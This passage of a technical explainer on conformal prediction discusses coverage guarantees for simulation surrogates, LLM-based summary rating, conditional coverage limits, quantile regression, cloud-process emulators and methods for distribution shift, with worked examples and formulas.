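The plasma simulations model blobs of hot gas using magnetohydrodynamics, which combines fluid flow with electromagnetism. The camera images come from MAST, an experimental fusion device in the UK, and the surrogate uses ten frames to predict the next ten. Coverage held for discharges similar to the calibration discharge but fell short for a dissimilar one. For global weather, Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated on about 710 forecasts from 2018, two a day, and tested on 2019.

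In the wave task, the network was trained on waves travelling twice as fast as those in the calibration and test sets. Coverage held because calibration used the slower waves, just as the Bergen model was calibrated for use in Oslo. Calibrating on the new kind of data also worked for a network with 409 million parameters that was trained on other equations and never on plasma. After calibration on 1,000 plasma simulations, its intervals had 89.95% coverage and an average width of 0.062. Calibration took 50 minutes, the longest in the study.

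A smaller version of that network, after further training on plasma, had intervals a quarter as wide, at 0.015. Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated it on its own training data, and the guarantee does not hold for such calibration, however similar the new cases are to the training cases. They called the choice "well justified" because the network would only be used on similar cases. The observed coverage of 89.78% suggests that the network had not memorised much, but nobody could have known that before testing it.

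Coverage is also too high in some results. For a different network on the wave equation, it was 94.9%, about five points above the target. Gopakumar and colleagues attribute this to the guarantee being only a lower bound, but there is also an upper bound. The paper gives the size of this calibration set as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another, with a test set of the same size. Chance could easily produce the excess if each set has 100 examples, but is very unlikely to if each has 1,000.

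The study also shows how unreliable uncalibrated error bars can be. On the same wave problem, dropout intervals meant to contain 90% of the values contained 4.45% before calibration and 90.30% after. The extra runs that dropout needs did not reliably narrow the intervals. The average width fell from 0.266 to 0.164 for convection and diffusion, but for waves at half speed it doubled from 0.330 to 0.669, and calibration took nearly eight minutes instead of 34 seconds.

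### Ninety percent of each cell is not ninety percent of fields

Both studies calibrate each output cell separately, with its own list of calibration errors and its own margin. This is why the method works as easily with 20 million outputs as with 32. It also means that the guarantee holds for each cell individually, not for the field as a whole.

Take a field of 10,000 cells with exactly 90% coverage in each. The average number of misses is the sum of the chances of a miss:

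$$\mathbb{E}[\text{misses}] = \sum_{c=1}^{10{,}000} P(Y_c \notin C_c) = 10{,}000 \times 0.1 = 1{,}000.$$

This is true however the cells depend on one another, but the dependence affects how the misses are spread across fields. If the cells were independent, almost every field would have between 900 and 1,100 misses. If they always missed together, nine fields in ten would have no misses and the tenth would miss in every cell. Real fields lie between these extremes. At 91.09% coverage, a Nordic forecast has about 1.8 million values outside their intervals on average.

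For someone who wants tomorrow's temperature in Oslo, the guarantee for one cell is the relevant one. An engineer who needs to know that no part of a battery will overheat needs joint coverage, meaning that with 90% probability the intervals contain the true values in every cell at once:

$$P\big(Y_c \in C_c \text{ for every cell } c\big) \ge 0.9.$$

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to cover every cell at once. It divides the allowed 10% of misses equally among the cells. With 10,000 cells, each cell's interval may miss only once in 100,000 fields, so a finite interval requires at least 99,999 calibration fields, which few people with a slow simulation have.

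A better way is to give each calibration field a single score, its largest error anywhere on the grid. Errors are usually larger in some places than in others, so the score first divides each one by a typical error for its cell, $w_c$, estimated from separate data:

$$S_i = \max_c \frac{|Y_{i,c} - \hat f_c(X_i)|}{w_c}.$$

The $k$-th smallest score is $\hat q$, and the interval in each cell is the prediction plus or minus $\hat q\,w_c$. The rank proof applies unchanged because each case again has one score, and nine calibration fields are enough for a finite 90% band. Covering all the cells together requires wider intervals than covering one. If the errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the margin would be 1.64 for one cell but 4.4 for all 10,000 together. Correlation between neighbouring cells reduces the difference, while occasional extreme errors increase it.

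Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, point out that a band wide enough for the worst location can be uninformative on hard problems. They instead use a band that contains at least 90% of the grid points in a field, with 90% probability. Their score is the 90th percentile of the scaled errors across the field's grid points, rather than the largest error.

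Stent and Boullé tested the method on simulated flow through a porous material, with 500 calibration fields, 1,000 test fields and 3,000 random re-splits. The share of fields that met the requirement varied around 90%, as the theory predicts. With an earlier method, the share was about 98%, and the bands were 1.16 to 2.37 times as wide. The method needs a second network to estimate the size of the error at each point, and they typically use 60% of the data for the main network, 30% for the second and 10% for calibration. The guarantee applies only to the grid used for calibration. When they ran the networks directly on a finer grid, coverage was zero.

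Other methods change what the band measures. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) scores each field by the square root of its summed squared errors, relative to an estimated scale. This limits the total error, but a large error in a small area can still go unnoticed. *Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Functional Surrogate Models* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the error by a small number of patterns, constructs a guaranteed set for those, and translates it back to the full output.

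### Predicting human ratings of summaries

The third application outputs a single number, so it avoids the problem of fields. Software companies increasingly use language models to judge the output of other language models, for example to check whether a summary is coherent. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, built a system that predicts the score human raters would give, from 1 to 5, and adds a 90% interval. If a summary needs a 4 to pass and the interval runs from 3 to 5, a developer can see that the prediction is too uncertain to determine whether the summary passes.

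In their system, a language model answers a checklist of 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about the summary, and a model of many small decision trees turns the answers into a score. Nguyen and Ghose chose trees because SHAP can compute exact attributions for them, so a developer can see which questions lowered the score. These trees give no error range, so Nguyen and Ghose added conformal prediction. They divide each error by an estimate of its likely size, which makes the intervals wider for harder cases.

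The data came from SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Four language models answered each checklist five times, giving 20 sets of answers per summary. Half the summaries went to training, 10% to calibration and 40% to testing, and all 20 sets for a summary stayed in the same split. Nguyen and Ghose describe the coverage on the test summaries as "quite close" to 90% for all four qualities.

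The 20 sets of answers for each summary share one human rating, so they are not independent cases. A calibration set of 100 summaries would contain 2,000 rows, but its coverage would vary about as much as with 100 independent cases. SummEval also has several summaries of each article, and the split kept all rows for a summary together but not all summaries of an article. Summaries of the same article could therefore appear in both training and test data, which would make the test easier than one on new articles.

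Nguyen and Ghose then corrupted the inputs by flipping 20%, 40% or 60% of the checklist answers. More flips gave wider intervals, which is desirable because the answers no longer resembled those in training. But they compared only the widths, so the experiment doesn't show whether the intervals widened enough to make up for worse predictions. They could have checked this by counting how often the intervals missed the summaries' human ratings, which were still available.

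Compute hardly matters here, because everything except the language models ran on a laptop, and an ensemble of tree models would also have been easy to run. Human ratings are the expensive part, and a tenth of them went to calibration.

### When labels cost more than computing

Gopakumar and colleagues describe the computation that conformal prediction requires as "near-zero", and their timings largely support this. Even 50 minutes on a laptop is little compared with training a large network. The claim is much weaker once the labelled cases needed for calibration are counted. Their surrogate for the Poisson equation used 5,000 simulations for training, the one for convection and diffusion used 3,000, and each used another 1,000 for calibration. For plasma, the main text gives 1,000 for training and 500 for calibration, although an appendix puts the calibration set at 100. For waves, the appendix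 gives 500 for training and twice as many, 1,000, for calibration.

Simulations of simple waves take little compute, but those of fusion plasma often take many hours on high-performance computers, according to *Evaluating imprecise probabilities in fusion plasma surrogates using conformal prediction* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2023). At ten hours each, 500 calibration simulations would take 5,000 hours, compared with six minutes for the calibration itself. An ensemble could use those 500 simulations for training, and training four extra networks might well take less compute than running the simulations. The ensemble would still have no coverage guarantee, and checking its coverage would require held-out simulations too.

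A smaller calibration set takes less time to produce. For convection and diffusion, Gopakumar and colleagues obtained at least the target coverage with 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 calibration cases, though they drew only one set of each size. Coverage varies more between small calibration sets than between large ones, but the extra variation may be acceptable when each case takes a day to produce.

Conformal prediction requires the fewest extra resources where labels accumulate anyway. A weather service has an archive of past forecasts, a property company learns the price of every flat that sells, and a hospital that buys a model often has records of how its earlier patients fared. Using these cases for calibration doesn't reduce the training data if the model's maker never had access to them.

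When labels are scarce, researchers sometimes use the same ones to build a model and to calibrate it. The plasma network, for example, was calibrated on its own training data. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* is a milder case, because it calibrates on the same held-out cases that it used to choose between versions of its network. The paper acknowledges that this makes the guarantee only approximate.

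Much of the team behind the surrogate study has since tried to calibrate without labels. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists the earlier method's need for extensive simulation data as a drawback. The new method calibrates on how far a surrogate's output violates the governing equation, which can be computed from the output without running the simulation. An output can nearly satisfy the equation and still be far from the true solution, so the method's guarantee about the violation doesn't extend to the error.

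## Why can a 90% interval be wrong for the case at hand?

The guarantee of split conformal prediction is an average over all cases, but a seller or a patient is only one case. Suppose that 90% of the flats in a city are ordinary, and that a valuation model always comes within 500,000 kroner of their sale price. The other 10% are penthouses, and the model misses every one of their prices by more than 1 million. An interval that reaches 600,000 kroner either side of the prediction contains the price of every ordinary flat and of no penthouse. Its coverage is still

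$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 90\%.$$

Split conformal prediction easily produces intervals like this. If 8% of flats are penthouses, a calibration set of 1,000 contains about 920 ordinary flats. The margin is the 901st smallest error, which almost always belongs to an ordinary flat and is therefore below 500,000 kroner. The intervals contain the prices of about 98% of ordinary flats and no penthouses, so coverage across all flats is again 90%.

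Conditional coverage is the coverage for cases with a given input or in a given group. Here it is 98% for ordinary flats and zero for penthouses, even though the marginal coverage is as promised. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor uses 95% intervals to tell each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough to make up for it.

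Vovk measured a milder imbalance in a spam filter whose prediction sets were meant to miss the right label 5% of the time. Over eight random splits of the data, they missed it for 5.75% of all messages, but for 3.6% of ordinary emails and 9.1% of spam.

The trouble with the penthouses comes from the interval's fixed width. When the scores are absolute errors, the interval is $2\hat q$ wide for every input, and the input only moves it up or down.

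### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, a method would have 90% coverage at every single input:

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}}) \mid X_{\text{new}} = x\big) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, for any distribution of the data and with a limited number of cases. Building on a result in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), Vovk proved that a method guaranteeing 90% coverage at every input under the same conditions must return useless intervals. At almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, its prediction set has infinite length at least 90% of the time. If the outcome is a label, the set includes each possible label at least 90% of the time, so with ten labels it contains at least nine on average.

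The proof compares two cities that are identical except for the prices of one rare kind of flat. These flats are so similar to one particular flat that only one sale in a million involves them, so a data set of 1,000 sales has less than a 0.1% chance of including one. In the second city, they sell for random prices, spread evenly between zero and 1 trillion kroner. To contain such a price 90% of the time, the intervals must be at least 900 billion kroner long on average. But the data from the two cities are almost always the same, so the method must return intervals about as long in the first city, where nothing is unusual. The argument works for any number in place of 1 trillion, so no finite length is enough.

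The result does not apply when many calibration examples share each input value. If a model's only input is the number of bedrooms, for example, an analyst can calibrate using only flats with the same number. Assumptions about the distribution can also make the right coverage possible at every input. The classical interval for linear regression achieves it when the relationship is linear and the noise is normal and equally large everywhere. Lei and Wasserman constructed a method whose coverage approaches the target at every input as the data grow, provided that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the inputs. They warn that it does not suit problems with many features.

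Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Raising the overall target to 99.5% is a simple way to get it. The misses are then 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group of that size, they make up only 5% of it. But the intervals become 43% wider if the noise is normal and equally large everywhere, and a finite interval requires at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19.

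They proved that no method can do substantially better. For an accepted share of misses $\alpha$ and a smallest group size $\delta$, the average length satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \ge \inf_{0\le c\le 1} \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L(1-c\alpha\delta),$$

if no single input has a positive probability. Here $L(t)$ is the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage $t$ when the distribution is known. Setting $c=1$ gives the simple method with its 99.5% target.

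Guaranteeing coverage for every possible group of inputs requires very wide intervals. When inputs never repeat exactly, a group of inputs can be chosen to match any set of cases, including those with the most extreme outcomes. For example, the flats with the most surprising prices can be listed by address. The intervals would therefore have to contain 95% of the outcomes even among the 10% of cases with the most extreme outcomes.

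### Widths that depend on the input

Two common repairs give up on a guarantee for every input and try to make the width follow the difficulty of the case. The simpler one divides each error by an estimate of its likely size, $\hat\sigma(x)$. This gives a normalized score and an interval of varying width:

$$S_i = \frac{|Y_i-\hat f(X_i)|}{\hat\sigma(X_i)}, \qquad C(x) = \hat f(x) \pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x).$$

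If $\hat\sigma$ is 0.2 million kroner for an ordinary flat and 1.2 million for a penthouse, and $\hat q$ is 2, the margins are 0.4 million and 2.4 million. Nguyen and Ghose's system for rating summaries used scores of this kind.

The original model stays as it is, but the method usually needs a second model to predict the size of the error. This second model must be trained on labelled cases that are not in the calibration set and, preferably, not in the original model's training set either.

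The guarantee is still only marginal. If the second model underestimates how hard penthouses are to predict, their intervals will again be too narrow. Brusaferri and Ballarino (2025) also point out in *Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* that the interval is always symmetric around the prediction, even when outcomes tend to fall on one side.

Conformalized quantile regression avoids the symmetry by using a different kind of model. Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). Instead of one price, the model predicts two quantiles for each flat, a low value that 5% of prices should fall below and a high value that 95% should fall below. For a quantile level $\tau$, training minimizes the pinball loss,

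$$\ell_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss for a prediction that is too low is 19 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when 95% of outcomes fall below the prediction.

The two predictions already form a range, but nothing guarantees its coverage. The calibration step measures how far each outcome lies outside its range, counting the distance as negative if the outcome is inside:

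$$E_i = \max\big\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(X_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(X_i)\big\}.$$

The $k$-th smallest of these scores, $Q$, then moves both ends of every range by the same amount:

$$C(x) = \big[\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x) - Q,\; \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x) + Q\big].$$

Suppose the model gives a range of 3.9 to 4.6 million kroner. If $Q$ is 0.1 million, the interval is 3.8 to 4.7 million. If the ranges were too wide and $Q$ is −0.1 million, the interval shrinks to 4.0 to 4.5 million.

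Sesia and Candès (2019) proved in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that this method is efficient in large samples under some additional assumptions. In smaller samples, it typically gave narrower intervals than another way of combining the same two ideas. The finite-sample guarantee is again only marginal, and any differences in width come entirely from the quantile model.

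The main drawback is that the user needs a quantile model. A hospital that has bought a deterministic model would have to train a quantile model itself. Some models can supply quantiles without quantile regression. Brusaferri and Ballarino drew many samples from a generative weather model and used the quantiles of the samples. This took so much computation that they used only 730 cases for calibration and 730 for testing.

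### Guarantees for chosen groups

Calibrating separately in each group gives a guarantee for each one without a second model. In the spam filter, Vovk calibrated separately on legitimate emails and on spam, and the miss rates became 5.1% and 5.2%. Each group then has a smaller calibration set, so its coverage varies more. Dividing 1,000 cases into ten equal groups raises the standard deviation of the coverage from 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases. The groups also cannot overlap, so penthouses and city-centre flats cannot be two separate groups if some flats are both.

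Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed this restriction. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every input if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

For a 90% target, the inner bracket is 0.1 when the interval contains the outcome and −0.9 when it doesn't. The function $f$ sets how much each case counts. The equation requires 90% marginal coverage if $f$ is 1 everywhere, and 90% coverage among penthouses if $f$ is 1 for penthouses and 0 for other flats. No useful method can satisfy the equation for every function, so the user chooses a limited set $\mathcal F$, built from a list of groups or other functions of the inputs.

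The method then replaces the single cutoff $\hat q$ with a function $g$ from that set, fitted to the calibration scores by quantile regression. As in full conformal prediction, the new case takes part in the fit, with a trial score $S$:

$$\hat g_S = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal F}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{1-\alpha}\big(S_i, g(X_i)\big) + \ell_{1-\alpha}\big(S, g(X_{n+1})\big).$$

To decide whether an outcome $y$ belongs in the prediction set, the method uses the score of $y$ as the trial score $S$ and keeps $y$ if $S$ is no larger than the fitted cutoff for the new case:

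$$S \le \hat g_S(X_{n+1}).$$

At the minimum of the loss, no small change to $g$ within the set can improve the fit. The hits and misses must therefore balance under each chosen $f$, apart from a small error caused by scores that lie exactly on the fitted cutoff. The new case enters the fit in the same way as the others, so on average the balance holds for it too.

For $K$ groups, which may overlap, the result is

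$$1-\alpha \le P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\big) \le 1-\alpha + \frac{K}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}.$$

With 1,000 calibration cases and five groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of the population is between 90% and 95%. The upper bound requires scores with a continuous distribution. Adding randomness to the prediction set makes the group's coverage exactly 90%.

This method works with a finished deterministic model and doesn't need a second model, but it requires the user to keep the calibration data and update a regression for every new case. Gibbs and colleagues found a way to do this without trying every trial score, and it ran on a 2020 laptop. A longer list of functions needs more data. With as many functions as cases, the regression can pass through every score, and all the intervals become infinite.

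The new method was tested on the violent crime rates of communities, with 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. Over 200 random splits, ordinary split conformal prediction reached its 90% target only on average over all communities. The new method also reached it when communities were weighted by their share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest shares, although those groups were not among the ones specified for the method.

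Another option is to calibrate on cases near the new one, as Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) do in *CONFEX*, a method for explaining how a person could change a model's decision. *CONFEX* gives equal weight to every calibration case within a set distance and ignores the rest. A 90% interval then needs at least nine neighbours to be finite. The guarantee applies to a case drawn from the neighbourhood, not to the exact input. Weighting sales by their distance from a flat is a geographic version of the same idea.

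### Six cloud processes

*Calibrated conformal prediction intervals for microphysical process rates* (Simm, Hoose and Beucler, 2026) compares plain split conformal prediction with conformalized quantile regression. Weather models calculate how fast water changes form inside clouds, but saving these rates for large simulations takes too much storage. Simm and her co-authors trained surrogates (which they call emulators) to recover six of the rates from variables such as temperature and the amounts of cloud water, rain and ice.

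The data came from 19 simulated days over central Europe, one for each month from January 2022 to July 2023. The emulators had 11.2 million training samples, with another 1.6 million for calibration and 1.6 million for testing. For each process, Simm and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network, and a quantile version of each. These are the results for the neural networks with a 90% target:

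| Process | Coverage, deterministic | Coverage, quantile | Average width, quantile relative to deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud droplets merge into raindrops | 90.0% | 89.8% | 27 times |
| Raindrops collect cloud droplets | 91.4% | 90.4% | 1.7 times |
| Rain evaporates | 87.6% | 90.1% | 5 times |
| Rain freezes | 90.5% | 89.0% | 1,200 times |
| Ice, snow and hail melt into rain | 90.0% | 90.6% | 1.4 times |
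| Droplets freeze onto ice particles | 90.7% | 89.4% | 3.7 times |

Across all three model types, coverage ranged from 87.6% to 92.0% for the deterministic emulators and from 86.4% to 90.6% for the quantile emulators. The deterministic emulators look better when judged by overall coverage and average width. Their coverage is about as close to the target as that of the quantile emulators, and the narrowest intervals for every process came from a deterministic emulator.

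Sorting the test cases by the size of the true rate reverses this conclusion. For the merging of cloud droplets, the deterministic emulators had almost 100% coverage for rates below $\hat q$ and far less than 90% for rates above it. The quantile emulators had about 90% coverage for rates of every size.

Most of the rates are tiny, so most of the errors are tiny too, which makes $\hat q$ tiny. A rate below $\hat q$ falls outside its interval only if the emulator overestimates it by more than $\hat q$. Large rates, which can matter most for heavy rain, get the same tiny margin and usually fall outside their intervals.

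The average width hides this because a method can lower it by missing the hard cases. Suppose 92% of rates are small and need a margin of about 1, while the other 8% are large and need a margin of 500. Using a margin of 1 for everything gives an average width of 2 and can still reach 90% coverage while missing all the large rates. Giving each group the margin it needs raises the average width to about 82, 41 times as much, although the intervals for small rates are no wider. Comparing average widths is therefore fair only between methods with similar coverage for the cases that matter.

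Sorting by the true rate is a severe test, because nobody knows the true rate when making the prediction. Even an interval with perfect conditional coverage at every input can miss unusually large outcomes more often than typical ones. If the inputs contained no information about the rate, every interval would be the same and would always miss the most extreme values. The quantile emulators could achieve even coverage because the inputs separate small rates from large ones fairly well.

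The overall coverage is also somewhat doubtful. It was off by two or three percentage points, but chance would move it by only a few hundredths of a point if the 1.6 million calibration cases and as many test cases were independent. Simm and colleagues suggest sampling variability or mild violations of exchangeability. The second is more plausible, since the calibration samples came from the same simulated days in 2022 as the training samples, while the test days were in 2023. For one quantile forest, calibration moved coverage away from the target, from 89.5% to 86.4%.

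The midpoint of a quantile emulator's two quantiles was also often a worse single prediction than the deterministic emulator's. For the rate at which cloud droplets merge, the deterministic network explained 77% of the variation and the quantile midpoint only 43%. A user who needs both a good single prediction and reliable intervals for large rates may have to run two models.

A simpler fix may be to measure errors on the logarithmic scale. The emulators predict the logarithm of the rate, but the fixed interval widths show that the plain method measured errors in the original units. Switching scales would need no new model and would give every case a margin of the same percentage instead of the same amount. Coverage would then be more uniform if percentage errors are similar for small and large rates.

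## What happens when new cases differ from the calibration cases?

Every guarantee so far requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) isolates the single step of the rank proof that uses this assumption. In that step, each of the $n+1$ errors must be equally likely to be the new flat's. If the market has become harder to predict since calibration, the large errors are more likely than the small ones to be the new flat's, so the new error falls below $\hat q$ less often than it should.

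Suppose a model's errors were normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ during calibration and have since doubled. With a large calibration set, the 90% margin is $1.645\sigma$, and the coverage of new cases is

$$P\big(|Y-\hat f(X)| \le 1.645\,\sigma\big) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{2}\right)-1 \approx 0.59,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. More calibration cases from the old market would only measure the old errors more precisely. If the errors had halved instead, coverage would be 99.9% and the intervals twice as wide as necessary. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high.

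A general rise in prices similarly lowers coverage, even if the errors are no more scattered than before. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 million kroner and flats that the model values at 4.3 million now sell for 10% more, coverage for those flats falls to 58%.

### Dependent cases and reused calibration sets

Coverage can also fall when the market has not changed. Suppose 1,000 calibration flats come from five buildings of 200 flats each, and the model makes the same error on every flat in a building, so the analyst effectively has five calibration cases. The 901st smallest error is then the largest of the five buildings' errors. A flat in a sixth building has a smaller error only 5 times in 6, so coverage is 83%.

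Dependence between successive cases is often less harmful, as Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain in *Predictive inference for time series*. They simulated a series in which each error shares some of its randomness with the previous $t$ errors, and calibrated on the last $n$ cases. The loss of coverage looked proportional to $t/n$, and they proved a bound of this kind for series whose distribution stays the same over time and whose dependence fades as cases get further apart. If each error depends on the previous ten and there are 1,000 calibration cases, the loss is on the order of one percentage point, because most of the calibration cases are too old to have any connection with the new one. However, this coverage is an average over many possible histories, and in any one history the misses tend to come in runs, because a large error today makes a large error tomorrow more likely.

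The rank proof also fails in the earlier example of choosing among twenty models on the calibration set. If the models are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, keeping the one with the smallest $\hat q$ lowers average coverage from 90% to about 75% with 19 calibration cases, but only to about 88% with 1,000. Real models tend to make similar errors on the same cases, which makes the drop smaller. Choosing the model on separate data avoids the drop.

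### Reweighting by a known ratio

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcome as it was. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for it with the density ratio $w(x)$, which measures how much more common an input $x$ is among new cases than among calibration cases. Calibration case $i$ and the new case get the weights

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

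The method treats the new case's unknown error as infinite. The margin is the smallest value at which the errors up to that value carry enough weight:

$$\hat q(x) = \min\Big\{q : \sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} p_i(x) \ge 1-\alpha\Big\}.$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary $k$-th smallest error.

In the earlier example, 10% of the city's flats are penthouses, and the model's errors on them are all larger than its errors on other flats. A company calibrates on 1,000 sales there, 100 of them penthouses, then moves to a market where half the flats are penthouses. The unweighted margin is the smallest penthouse error, so coverage drops to about 50%. The density ratio is $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for penthouses and $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ for other flats, which gives each group half of the calibration weight. This raises the margin to the 81st smallest of the 100 penthouse errors. The intervals then contain the prices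 of all the other flats and about 80% of the penthouses, or 90% overall.

Weighting makes the margin less stable, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine it. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is $(\sum_i w(X_i))^2 / \sum_i w(X_i)^2$, which gives 360 in this example instead of 1,000. If the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% interval is infinite. This happens when the calibration set contains too few cases similar to the new one.

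The guarantee requires the right ratio and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcome, so it does not hold after a general rise in prices. Every kind of new input must also be possible among the calibration cases. Partial dependence curves can violate this condition because they use artificial inputs, such as eight bedrooms in 12 square metres. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a corresponding method for label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the inputs that go with each outcome do not.

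The user usually has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If it gives an input the probability $\hat p(x)$ of being new, then $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ estimates the ratio, up to a constant factor that cancels out of the weights. This requires new inputs but not their outcomes.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using linear regression as the model. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal intervals had 90.2% coverage when the test cases were like the calibration cases. When they resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by the true ratio raised it to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios gave 91.0%.

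The test was favourable because resampling leaves the relation between inputs and outcome intact, and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, assumes. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, but the intervals based on it were still much longer in some trials.

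As in the unweighted case, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how a stricter target can give the desired coverage for most calibration sets and extends the analysis to estimated ratios.

### Fixed weights and a bound on the loss

Often nobody knows the ratio, or the relation between inputs and outcome is itself drifting. Barber and colleagues let the analyst choose weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ between 0 and 1 in advance, with higher weights for cases that are likely to resemble the new one. The new case gets a weight of 1 and an infinite error, and the margin comes from the weighted errors as before. They proved that, for any distribution of the data,

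$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R, R^{i})}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Here $R$ is the list of all $n+1$ errors, and $R^i$ is the list after the new case and case $i$ have swapped places. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change the distribution of the list, so the distances are zero and the full guarantee holds, which is not assured when weighting by an inaccurate density ratio.

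For data that arrive in order, a natural choice is to multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. If the cases are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step, the bound limits the loss of coverage to 2 percentage points. After an abrupt change, the limit is 37 points once 100 new cases have arrived and 5 points after 300. With faster decay, the method would adapt sooner but have fewer effective calibration cases.

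The bound can be loose. In the example of the doubled errors, it guarantees only 49% coverage with equal weights, but the true coverage is 59%. The coverage loss it allows can also be large for a time series with strong short-term dependence, so Barber and Pananjady used a different measure. More importantly, the distances are unknown in practice. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026), which lets the weights depend on the data, acknowledges that a single stream is not enough to compute the distances in the corresponding version of Barber and colleagues' bound.

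Barber and colleagues tested their method on electricity transfers between two Australian states, using 3,444 readings from two and a half years. They predicted each transfer from prices and demand with a linear regression, which they refitted at every step, as full conformal prediction requires. As a control, they repeated the test with the readings in random order.

| Method, with a 90% target | Coverage | Average width | Coverage in random order |
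|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| More weight on recent errors | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| The same, with a regression that also favours recent data | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

The control shows that the shortfall came from the order of the data. Coverage with equal weights was lowest in the middle of the period, when transfers were noisier. Changing how the model was fitted gave the narrowest intervals, but a hospital that bought its model can't do that. It could still weight the errors, though the intervals would be somewhat wider.

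### Adjusting the target after each outcome

If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, a user can correct the intervals without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

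where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With a 90% target and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The value of $\alpha_t$ cannot run away. Below 0 the interval is infinite, so the next outcome is a hit and $\alpha_t$ rises. Above 1 the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up the first $T$ updates gives

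$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

This bound requires no assumptions about the data or the model. If $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so the share of misses is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 predictions, but only within about 18 points after 1,000.

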